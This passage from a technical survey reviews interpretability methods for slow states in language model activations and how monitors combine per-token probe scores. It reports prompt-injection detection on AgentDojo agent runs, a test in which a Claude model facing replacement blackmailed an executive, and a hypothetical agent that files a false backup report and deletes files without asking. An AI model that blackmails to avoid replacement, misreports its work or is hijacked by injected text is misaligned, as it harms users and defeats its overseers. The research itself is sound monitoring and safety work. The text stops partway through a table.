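Bhalla and colleagues keep a more conventional SAE and divide its dictionary in advance. The first 20% of about 16,000 features are "high-level" and the rest "low-level". The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level ones fill in what is left. A contrastive loss then makes the high-level code $\mathbf{z}_t$ resemble the code of the token just before it. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighboring tokens, half of this loss is

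$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, and the other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. In words, each token's code should be closer to its own predecessor than to the predecessors of other tokens in the batch.

The comparison with other pairs prevents the trivial solution of a code that never changes. In a batch of two, a code with similarity 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other pair's has a fraction of $2.46/(2.46+1.11) = 0.69$ and a loss of 0.37. A code that never changes has similarity 1 to both, so its fraction is 0.5 and its loss is 0.69. High-level features therefore have to be steady within a text and different between texts.

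The loss sets no particular timescale. A feature that stays on for 10 tokens differs between adjacent tokens in about one pair out of ten, and one that stays on for 1,000 tokens differs in about one pair out of a thousand. Once a feature lasts more than a few dozen tokens, lasting longer hardly lowers the loss.

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the features contain by training probes on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The probes predicted the subject of a question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs clearly beat two ordinary kinds of SAE on the first two tasks and did as well or slightly worse on the third. Within the Temporal SAE, the high-level features held more information about subject and question than the low-level features did, while both groups held about equal information about part of speech. In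 a text spliced from four sources, the strongest features changed at the boundaries, though some stayed active into the next, unrelated passage.

One of their ablations comes closest to measuring a trade-off. They replaced the neighboring token in the loss with a random one up to 25 tokens back, and compared probes that read five features of Pythia-160M. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 points, while accuracy on part of speech fell by 10. Enlarging the high-level group from 20% to half of the dictionary had a similar effect, with a gain of 9 points and a loss of 8. An SAE with about 20 active features per token has fewer left for the current word when it uses more of them for lasting content. Allowing more active features might remove this conflict, but it would not change the Gabor bound, which is a separate limit.

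Smoothness tests support the split between slower high-level features and faster low-level ones at short range. In one test, Bhalla and colleagues split each feature's values into averages and differences over three levels, as in a Haar transform, and divided fast power by slow power. The ratio was 3.9 for high-level features in Gemma-2-2B and 14.0 for low-level ones. Three levels cover only eight tokens, so features lasting 20 tokens and 2,000 tokens would get similar scores.

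### A decay rate for every feature

Luo and colleagues let training choose how long each feature lasts. For each feature, their Persistent SAE computes a sparse activation $a(t)$ at token $t$, as usual, and folds it into a running state $h(t)$:

$$h(t) = \lambda\, h(t-1) + (1-\lambda)\, a(t)$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. If carrying a feature forward improves the reconstruction, training raises that feature's coefficient $\lambda$, which can approach but not exceed 0.999.

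The idea has a precursor in LSTMs, recurrent networks common in language modeling before transformers. An LSTM passes a state from word to word, and a forget gate with a value $f$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of each unit's content is kept. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) defines a unit's timescale as $T = -1/\ln f$, the number of words over which its content shrinks to 37%. In an LSTM trained on news text, over 90% of the timescales were below 10 words. Statistical links between words weaken roughly as a power law, which is slower than any single exponential, but many exponentials with different rates can add up to a power law. When Mahto and colleagues fixed the timescales to follow the distribution that produces this power law, perplexity fell from 61.4 to 59.7, with the largest gains on rare words. Switching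 off units with timescales of 20 to 300 words hurt predictions of rare words most, while switching off the fastest units hurt predictions of the most common words.

The forget gate is part of the LSTM, so a unit's timescale is a property of the model. A transformer has no such gate, and the coefficient $\lambda$ describes a filter that the analyst has added. The value of $\lambda$ therefore doesn't establish whether the transformer itself stores slowly changing information.

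A one-token event of strength 1 enters the state at strength $1-\lambda$ and is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each later token, so its half-life is $\ln 0.5/\ln\lambda$ tokens. The last two columns of the table give the state's signal-to-noise ratio divided by that of the raw activation $a(t)$, assuming independent noise at each token. One column is for a one-token event at the moment it occurs, and the other is for a shift that has lasted much longer than the half-life.

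| λ | Half-life (tokens) | Event's strength on entry | One-token event vs. noise | Lasting shift vs. noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10% | × 0.44 | × 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1% | × 0.14 | × 14 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.1% | × 0.045 | × 45 |

A state with $\lambda = 0.99$ makes a lasting shift 14 times easier to see and a brief event 7 times harder. An analyst who stored only the states could still recover the raw activation using $a(t) = \big(h(t)-\lambda h(t-1)\big)/(1-\lambda)$.

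The training setup makes very slow features hard to learn. Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens and reset every state to zero at the start of each sequence. At the maximum coefficient, $\lambda = 0.999$, a feature that is active at every token reaches only 23% of its full level by the end of the sequence. In the invented run, the false backup report comes 49,900 tokens before the deletion, so even at this coefficient, decay would leave about $2\times10^{-22}$ of the report's trace.

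### How slow the learned features are

The learned coefficients are much smaller than those in the table. On Pythia-160M the median was about 0.13, so a typical feature's state comes almost entirely from the current token. Even at the 95th percentile, about 0.44, the half-life is less than one token. Luo and colleagues call the top 1% of features slow, and their examples have coefficients of 0.37 to 0.70 on Pythia and 0.77 to 0.92 on Gemma-2-2B, which give half-lives of at most about 2 and 8 tokens. Strongly active features are somewhat slower than the median suggests, since half of the total state on Pythia and about two thirds on Gemma came from the previous token, but these are still the timescales of phrases.

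The short training sequences explain only part of this. When Luo and colleagues lengthened them from 32 to 512 tokens, the median on Pythia-160M rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. The objective probably matters more. In ordinary SAEs, adding back a feature's value from one token earlier removed less than 1% of the reconstruction error, so training gains little from memory. The shape of the decay may also contribute. If a feature's trace drops quickly and then lingers, as the power law suggests, a single exponential cannot fit both stages, and matching the first tokens favors a small coefficient.

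Short half-lives were nevertheless enough to track a topic. Luo and colleagues spliced together exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject. The probe reached an AUC of 0.80 using the states of the slowest 1% of Gemma's features, compared with 0.83 using all features and 0.56 using a random 1%. In one spliced text, the similarity of the slow features' states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, while the gap for their raw activations at single tokens was only 0.03. Apparently, these features activate only slightly more for some subjects at each token, and averaging over several tokens makes the difference clear.

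Luo and colleagues also ran a control that isolates the effect of averaging. They took an ordinary SAE for Gemma, applied the same $\lambda$ to every feature, and retrained only the decoder.

| λ for every feature | Variance explained | AUC for subject, all features |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

Longer averages describe the current token much less well but improve the decoding of the subject, up to a point. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the average presumably reaches back into the previous subject. This is the clearest trade-off in these studies, but it arises only because a single average is used for both purposes. The Persistent SAE keeps its variance explained at 0.73 by giving most features short memories. Its subject decoding never reaches the 0.91 of the crude average with $\lambda = 0.9$, so its advantage is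 that 164 features hold most of the subject information.

### Explaining slow features

Explanation scores look like further evidence of a trade-off. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the contexts where it was most active, then use the description to predict the feature's activity in new contexts.

| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent, fast features (fastest half) | 0.93 | 0.89 |
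| Persistent, slow features (slowest 1%) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Temporal, low-level group | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Temporal, high-level group | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary (BatchTopK) | 0.91 | 0.87 |

For the Persistent SAE, however, the test scored the raw activation $a(t)$ rather than the lasting state. The score therefore depended on predicting the tokens at which a slow feature receives an update, which have little to do with what the state represents. Luo and colleagues found that slower features activate more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions. Suppose a feature represents cosmology but receives its updates mostly at commas and periods. A judge given this correct description would predict activity at "lensing" and "galaxy" and score badly. On Gemma, the raw activations of slow features even jump more from token to token than those of fast features.

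The low scores therefore don't establish whether slow content is hard to explain. A description such as "terms related to cosmology and advanced scientific concepts" is so vague that it could fit many features. A fairer test would give the judge whole passages and ask in which ones the state is high.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, built a test of roughly this kind, along with SAEs that describe passages instead of tokens. They averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. They then sampled 1,000 features and counted one as high-level if at least six of its ten strongest contexts, all from different documents, shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could account for. The share of high-level features was 34.8% for the chunk SAE and 17.2% for an ordinary one. So broad features can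 pass a test of meaning when the test is applied to passages. However, the criterion favors broad features by design, and a clear feature for the word "the" would fail it.

Chunk SAEs also do better where wording is misleading. Wang and colleagues searched for passages where a model backtracks in its reasoning, after removing cue words such as "wait". The chunk SAE still found 66% of these passages, while the Temporal SAE and an ordinary SAE each found under 5%. However, a code for a 512-token chunk cannot show which sentence contained the change of plan. An average over the chunk can't be broken down by token, unlike the state of a Persistent SAE.

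### Detecting a prompt injection 350 tokens later

Luo and colleagues tested the practical value of slow features on prompt injection, an attack in which an email, web page or tool result contains instructions meant to hijack an agent. The agent may act on these instructions long after reading them, so a lasting signal would be useful for monitoring.

The researchers took runs from AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle banking, travel and office tasks, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. They compared runs without a prompt injection to runs in which the attack failed, because a successful attack would have left an obvious trace, such as a money transfer, and a probe could have recognized that instead of the injection. They then ran each transcript through Gemma-2-2B, which served as an outside monitor. The probe was trained on Gemma's activations at the last token of the untrusted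 text and applied unchanged at points up to 350 tokens later.

Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the best detection at the injected text. Further on, their accuracy fell toward chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal up to the last point. This matches the trade-off in the table of half-lives, but the published coefficients are too small for the signal to be only a decaying trace of the injected text. With $\lambda = 0.92$, the slowest published example, a trace shrinks to about $10^{-13}$ of its original size over 350 tokens. Keeping even a tenth of it would require a coefficient above 0.993. Unless a few of the other slow features have coefficients that high, something must have reactivated the slow features along the way.

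Luo and colleagues allow for this and suggest that the signal comes from both decay and renewed activation. Gemma could renew the activation by attending to the injection from any later token. Later text could also renew it. For example, an agent may write that it will ignore a suspicious instruction, which makes the text of the rest of the run differ from that of a harmless one. Masking such remarks, or blocking Gemma's attention to the injected text, would help separate these two sources of renewal.

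The decline of the fast features may also arise because the probe was trained at one point and applied later. The same readout can stop working even if the information is still there. Other fast features might indicate the injection at token 350, and a probe trained at that distance could find them.

A second experiment tested causation. The researchers appended a question asking whether to flag the run, and turned each probe into a direction in activation space by adding up its 128 most important features. They then pushed Gemma's activation at the last token of the question along this direction, by 10% of its length. At every distance, the direction from slow features shifted the answer toward "yes" more strongly and consistently than those from ordinary SAEs. This shows that the direction affects the monitor's judgment, but not that Gemma had been using the slow state, because the researchers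 added the push themselves just as Gemma answered. Repeating the push with an unrelated yes-or-no question would show whether the direction concerns injections or simply makes "yes" more likely.

As Luo and colleagues point out, the experiment also leaves open whether anything like this state influenced the original agent. The activations come from a 2-billion-parameter model that read the run of a different model, an agent with 70 billion parameters. That may be good enough for monitoring, but not for explaining why an agent deleted a folder.

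### Disagreements between the methods

The methods differ on who should decide what counts as slow.

| Method | What makes a feature slow | Tokens that training connects |
|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | A mixture of the past can imitate it | All earlier tokens in the sequence |
| Bhalla and colleagues | It belongs to a preset 20% group | Neighbors (up to 25 apart in one variant) |
| Luo and colleagues | It has a high learned coefficient | Up to 256 |
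| Wang and colleagues | It describes a whole chunk | 32 to 512 per chunk |

Luo and colleagues object to any preset division because the researcher's choice then shapes what the SAE finds. They trained their own Temporal SAE and measured how long activations kept pointing along each feature's direction, at lags of up to 512 tokens. This measure did not clearly separate the high-level and low-level groups, but it ranked the Persistent SAE's features in the order of their coefficients.

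This need not contradict Bhalla and colleagues, who measured the largest jump between neighboring tokens, because a feature can change gently and still fade within 20 tokens. But the two groups' results also differ on the same measure. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues report jumps of 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for low-level ones. Luo and colleagues used the same layer, the same number of active features and nearly the same dictionary size, but their version gave the opposite order, with 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones. On Gemma, both groups found high-level features smoother. The separation on Pythia evidently depends on details of the training, and an independent replication would be useful.

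Results on reconstruction conflict too. Lubana and colleagues found that their method explained about as much variance as ordinary SAEs, 79% on web text in Gemma. Luo and colleagues retrained it on half as many tokens and got 62%, against 73% for an ordinary SAE. They also object to the method's size, because the attention step adds about a billion parameters to an SAE that otherwise has 75 million. On Gemma, its full code has about 3,700 active entries per token, too many to read feature by feature. Both groups had an interest in the outcome, and the shorter training may have hurt Lubana's larger network more.

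Wang and colleagues' more basic criticism of Temporal SAEs is that they still have to reproduce every individual token, including its spelling and formatting. One of Wang and colleagues' own variants predicts the average activation of the next chunk from that of the current one, processing the two separately so that no information leaks between them. A subject shared by both chunks helps with this prediction, while details of wording rarely do. In a test of finding another passage from the same document with few words in common, this variant ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. The same criticism applies to the Persistent SAE, whose coefficients also come from reconstructing single tokens, and is consistent with the finding that those coefficients stay small.

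All of this evidence comes from short texts and models with at most 12 billion parameters. The garden-path sentences had 20 to 40 tokens, the dialogs had 350, and the longest lag measured was 512 tokens. Larger models may well differ, since Luo and colleagues found that the median coefficient mostly rose with size across ten models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It was 0.13 in the smallest Pythia and 0.34 in the largest. They suggest that larger models track longer dependencies, but a coefficient of 0.34 still corresponds to a half-life of less than one token.

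## Experiments on whether activations store slow states

An agent can follow an instruction for 100,000 tokens even if no activation in between encodes it, because attention can retrieve the instruction from the cache. A filter for slow components would then miss a rule that the agent was following the whole time.

A model can have a slow process without having a component that changes slowly. Finding such a component also isn't proof of a slow process, since some features stay high through 20,000 tokens of tables simply because every token belongs to a table.

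At least three mechanisms can keep behavior steady over a long text:

- Retrieval: a late token attends directly to the source, such as the instruction at token 400.
- Storage: tokens after the source hold its content in their own activations, keys and values, so the effect would survive the loss of the source.
- Fresh inference: the model works out the condition again from recent text. An agent that sees ten careless commands in its record may continue with an eleventh.

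A model's depth limits how long its activations can store a state. An activation can only take in content from other positions at the layer below, so every transfer between tokens uses up a layer. *Thinking Outside the Box* derives that if attention reaches back over $W$ tokens, including the current one, content can travel at most $L(W-1)$ tokens in a model with $L$ layers. A state that passed only from each token to the next could therefore travel at most 80 tokens in an 80-layer model. To last longer, it needs long-range attention or has to pass through the text. When an agent writes "backup confirmed" in its notes, the limit resets because the written words enter at the first layer.

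### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most thorough search for a lasting state concerns emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions that conveyed the emotion without naming it. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all stories for an emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogs. This gave one vector per emotion, which they mostly used at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

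The vectors responded most strongly where a story expressed or implied the emotion, even though averaging over whole stories should favor content that lasts. Other tests also suggested that the representations are local. In eight prompts where the user's feelings differed from those that would suit a reply, readings at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with readings at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11). The readings at the colon were also the better predictor of those in the reply (0.87 against 0.59). In sentences about two people with different emotions, a later word such as "her" brought back the right person's emotion in the later layers, as expected if the model retrieves it.

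One result suggests that emotional context persists somewhat in activations. In two versions of a prompt, a user wrote that things in a marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good", then described an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, activation of the "happy" vector differed slightly between the versions throughout the shared description, and the difference grew again at the colon. But the model could also have used attention to retrieve the word "hard" or "good" at each token of the description.

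Sofroniew and colleagues then trained a classifier to find a lasting state. In their dialogs, a preamble gave a character's emotion, and the character then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier had to choose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. It was right 39% of the time when the topic was neutral and 71 to 83% of the time in the other conditions. On ordinary documents, its readings were weak and the passages it scored highest contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogs. The researchers conclude that a lasting emotional state, if there is one, is probably nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values, where attention can recall it. They do not rule out a persistent activation that their probes missed.

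The vectors do affect behavior. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early snapshot of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, scaled to 5% of the activations' usual length, raised the rate to 72%, while subtracting it or adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero. Because the researchers steered throughout the test, the result shows how a sustained change in activations would affect behavior, but not that the model sustains one on its own.

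Brief events can produce a smooth curve of readings. On a programming task with an impossible speed requirement, activation of the "desperate" vector rose as attempts failed and fell after the model used a trick to pass the tests. Suppose such a vector peaks on one token in 20 during the first attempt and on three in 20 during the third. Its average over 1,000 tokens would triple, even though no peak lasts longer than one token. Slow SAE features may also reflect repeated brief activations, since later text can reactivate them.

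### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Tracking a state with a fixed vector assumes that the vector means the same thing late in a text as at the beginning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this assumption, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They added yes-or-no questions to the end of a conversation, followed each with "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and recorded the activation at the answer. A logistic regression found a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers. If $\phi(q,a)$ is its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin

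$$M = \sum_i \Big(\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\Big)$$

is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when the order has reversed.

In a warm-up experiment, the user declared an "opposite day" and the model's scripted replies included two false answers. The margin turned negative even for unrelated science questions, and a direction for ethics also reversed. Perhaps these directions had always tracked the answer the model was expected to give rather than truth. To rule this out, the researchers trained new probes on data that included opposite-day prompts labeled with the real facts.

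The more robust direction still reversed for some content. The researchers replayed a published conversation about AI consciousness and a role-play in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. General science questions roughly kept their margin in both. Questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences), reversed. The model's answers changed as well:

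| Questions | Conversation | Correct with no conversation | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | Consciousness | 99% | 95% |
| General science | Chakras | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | Chakras | 78% | 0% |

Other models had written these conversations, but the effect was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies. Science fiction stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed somewhat less than the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed at all.

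Such a reversal can mean either that the model now treats the statement differently or that it now encodes truth differently. Suppose the activation contains the term $c\,s\,\mathbf{u}$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a statement the model treats as true and $-1$ for one it treats as false, and $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which end of the direction $\mathbf{u}$ stands for truth. A fixed probe measures the product $cs$, so its reading changes sign if either the code $c$ or the state $s$ flips. A researcher might therefore mistake a change in the code for a change in what the model treats as true.

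In the two replayed conversations, the science questions kept their sign, so the code had not flipped for everything. The model most likely treated certain statements as true within the role it was playing, which is close to Lampinen and colleagues' interpretation. But a code that changed for only one topic would give the same result. In some conversations, steering along a direction before the answer had opposite effects at different points. This makes a change of code more plausible, but the steering was applied at different positions from the probes, so it doesn't directly test what they measured.

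In a scripted debate, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and after a few turns the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A state that had built up slowly over the conversation should not reverse within one message, so the model seems to have inferred the role from whoever was speaking.

### Plans before and after reasoning

A plan would also be a slow state, because it has to hold over many actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for one in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model moved toward a goal through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with the whole grid written out in its prompt. The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began reasoning and the last three before it gave its first move.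 They then used a small network to try to predict the next ten moves at once from these activations.

It predicted the next move correctly in 66.5% of cases from activations after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before. The later activations also gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations did better, with 7.3% of five-move sequences predicted entirely correctly. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which reasoning improves the choice of the next action but weakens longer plans.

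The evidence for the second half of that trade-off is weak. With 300 test runs, 7.3% is about 22 runs. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but that baseline is easy to beat because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction. If a move repeats the previous one 60% of the time, guessing "right" for all five moves would succeed in $0.25 \times 0.6^4 = 3.2\%$ of cases.

The network may also have inferred later moves from a map of the grid stored in the activations, rather than from a stored plan. A separate probe recovered the contents of the grid's cells with 75% accuracy before reasoning and 60% after, and the rough positions of the agent and the goal are enough to guess some of the later moves. If the model has written a route into its reasoning, its final tokens need to hold only the next move, since attention can retrieve the rest from the text. A probe on three tokens would then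 make it look as if the model had lost its plan.

Patching results fit this interpretation. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. The model's choice changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens, where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The model may therefore reread the grid when it acts and make little use of the copy the probes found. The researchers call these tests preliminary, and copies in other layers could have hidden the effect of a single-layer patch.

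Kaur and colleagues used probes to track success at each step in a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. They labeled steps by comparing their estimated chances of success with those of reference steps, and left ambiguous ones unlabeled. This procedure, conformal prediction, kept the rate of each kind of labeling error below 10%. The probes for steps 2 to 10 were 83 to 100% accurate on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, and 60 to 95% accurate in ALFWorld, a simulated home. The test sets seem to have been tiny, since every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples.

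They also trained a separate probe for each step, so good accuracy at steps 3 and 9 doesn't show that the same direction marks success at both, as a stored state would require. Applying the step-3 probe at step 9 would test this, though a failure could again mean that the encoding had changed. Steering once, at step 3, improved task accuracy by only 1.1%.

In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on the activation just before each action to predict whether an agent needed to compress its context or recall evidence that had left it. A language model had labeled these needs at 72,912 decision points from agent runs. The probes reached AUCs of 0.83 for compression and 0.77 for recall, compared with 0.76 and 0.55 for predictions from simple facts such as context length, number of turns and type of tool.

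The researchers then removed everything except the task description and the two most recent rounds of interaction, which left 26% of the tokens, and recomputed the activations. The AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.78 for compression and from 0.78 to 0.76 for recall. The model can therefore compute most of the signal afresh from a short context. Averaging the activations over all tokens lowered the AUCs to 0.71 for compression and 0.70 for recall. A state present at every token would survive averaging and might even become clearer, so these signals seem to form near the point of decision.

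### Persona drift over many turns

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and others that models drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined the behavior of 23 models in long coding sessions, including one of 9,643 agent steps, and found drift in models from several companies. Compaction did not reliably reset the drift. Any drift that survives compaction must come from the summary or from the text that remains.

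The best measurement in activations is by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, in up to 1,200 responses each. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation as its usual self minus its average across the characters. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant end, it began to claim a birthplace and years of work experience.

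They then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model playing the user, and averaged the position on the axis over every response. Conversations about coding and writing stayed near the assistant end. Conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI drifted away from it in all three models.

The latest user message accounts for much of what looks like a slowly changing state. Features of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position.

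A model with no memory of its own could produce both numbers. Suppose the position is the effect of the latest message plus independent noise, and the message explains a share $r$ of the variance. If the effects of successive messages have correlation $\rho$, the latest message explains the share

$$\frac{r\,(1-\rho)^2}{2\,(1-r\rho)}$$

of the variance in the change. With $r = 0.65$ and $\rho = 0.55$, this is 10%. The drift would then be in the user's messages, and the model would follow them.

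However, earlier turns could still have a lasting influence despite these numbers. A message about grief usually comes from a conversation that has been about grief for some time, so it also reflects the earlier turns. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier turns, researchers could ask the same neutral question after a long therapy conversation and after a long coding conversation. In another, similar experiment by Lu and colleagues, the model first answered an unrelated question in an assigned role and then received a harmful request. The further its first response was from the assistant end, the more often it complied with the request (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Earlier turns therefore matter, but the role instruction was still in the context, so the model could attend to it directly.

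Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy, activation capping. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the axis and $\tau$ the lowest permitted position on it, they replaced each activation $\mathbf{h}$ by

$$\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\; 0).$$

This leaves values above $\tau$ unchanged and raises lower values to $\tau$. Applied at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80, it reduced harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. Because it acts at every token, it would work equally well whether the model stores a persona or infers it anew each time.

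### Separating storage from retrieval

A probe would give the same reading whether the model stores the state in later activations or rereads it from the early text, so telling these apart requires interventions. One experiment uses two runs that differ only in an early rule. Run A has "ask before deleting" and run B has "delete freely", and the text after the rule is identical up to the moment of decision. If both runs then act alike, the rule has no effect at that point. If A asks and B deletes, changing the cache can show how the rule reaches the decision.

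| Change to run A | If the model retrieves the rule | If later tokens store it |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention from the deciding tokens to the rule | Stops asking | Still asks |
| Give the rule the keys and values it has in run B | Deletes | Still asks |
| Give all tokens between rule and decision their keys and values from run B | Still asks | Deletes |

If the model does both, either change may fail alone but work in combination with the other. Transplanting activations then shows what a token holds at each layer. In the experiment with coffee and tea, the last token held a pointer in the middle layers and the answer only in later layers.

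Experiments that block attention can give misleading results. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with Qwen3-8B. The model had to repeat a name from a short prompt, for example after reading that Einstein is a friend. The researchers stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but the position that produced the answer still could. They set the blocked attention weights to zero after computing them, so the remaining weights did not grow to compensate. Almost half the time, the model then gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it often gave a wrong name or none.

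The other words had mainly been helping the model retrieve the name, not storing it. In those two formats, attention from the answering position to the name had also dropped. When He and colleagues restored it to its original strength, almost all answers referred to the right person again. They found that other words stored the name itself only in special cases, such as the phrase "a physicist" next to "Einstein".

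*Thinking Outside the Box* removes the source text from the cache. Five models read a secret code followed by filler, with a cache that kept only the latest 512 tokens. In one condition, the cache retained the keys and values that the model had computed while older text was still available. In the other, the model recomputed the keys and values from the last 512 tokens alone. Any advantage of the retained cache must come from information stored in the retained keys and values. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

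Just after the final position lost access to the code, accuracy with the retained cache was 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B, 97% for Mistral 7B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 47% and 32% for two Qwen models. These results may reflect storage over only a few tokens, because most of the roughly ten tokens in the closing question still had direct access to the code, and the final position could have received it through them. With a longer introduction and the code eight tokens further back, accuracy was 56% for Llama and near chance for both Qwen models, but still 96% for Glimmer and 89% for Mistral.

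A harder version avoids this problem. The prompt began with a notice that the code would follow a certain marker, and the code left the cache 32 to 256 tokens before the end. When fewer than 512 tokens of filler separated the notice from the marker, Glimmer averaged 95% and Mistral 54%. With 512 or more, they averaged 63% and 40%, and the other three models were close to chance.

Transformers can store content in later tokens, but how well they do it varies greatly. Glimmer and Mistral use limited-window attention in their published designs, so they may have learned to pass content forward during training. Llama and the tested Qwen models can normally attend to all earlier tokens, so training may have put less pressure on them to do this. The models also differ in size and training data. A wrong answer doesn't prove that nothing was stored.

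Researchers could apply the same comparison to the slide into careless batch work in the invented run. The slide has no single source to block, but they could rerun the agent's last decisions many times with three versions of the context. The first keeps everything, the second drops the text before token 90,000 but retains the later tokens' keys and values, and the third recomputes the later tokens without the earlier text. Suppose the agent deletes without asking in 80%, 70% and 40% of the reruns, respectively. Direct retrieval from the earlier text would then account for 10 points and storage in later tokens for 30, while the remaining 40 would occur with the recent text alone. Every version should keep the first few tokens of the run, because removing these heavily attended tokens can disrupt the output for unrelated reasons.

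## Combining token scores in long inputs

A probe that reads a state at every token produces one score per token, or 100,000 scores for the invented run. A monitor usually has to combine these scores into a single verdict, such as whether the run contains a dangerous request. The rule for combining them determines which timescales the monitor can detect, even if the probe is equally accurate at every token.

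Let $z_t$ be the score at token $t$ in an input of $N$ tokens. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds a threshold.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t z_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ |
| Last token | $z_N$ |
| Rolling mean | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} z_j$ |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t = e^{m_t}/\sum_j e^{m_j}$ |

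The rolling-mean rule averages the scores in every stretch of $w$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The attention-weighted rule learns a second score, $m_t$, for how much each token should count. In a variant called the softmax rule, $m_t$ is a multiple of the token's score $z_t$, so tokens with high scores count more.

### Dilution and false alarms

A dangerous request of 50 tokens makes up 0.05% of a 100,000-token input. If each of its tokens scores 10 points above the rest, the mean score rises by only 0.005 points, and ordinary differences between documents will probably hide this increase.

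The maximum avoids this dilution, but each additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If every harmless token independently has a chance of 1 in 100,000 of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm on the whole input is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^N,$$

which is 1% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 100,000. The last-token rule has neither problem, but it depends on the model having brought the relevant information to the final position.

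A rolling mean over 50 tokens reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven. It also shrinks a one-token event to a fiftieth of its height. All 50 windows that contain the event rise equally, so the smoothed scores show only roughly where it happened.

The next table gives the strength of three events relative to the noise under each rule, assuming independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every token. The last row gives the threshold that keeps false alarms to at most 1% of 100,000-token inputs.

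| Event | Mean | Maximum | Rolling mean, 50 tokens | Rolling mean, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
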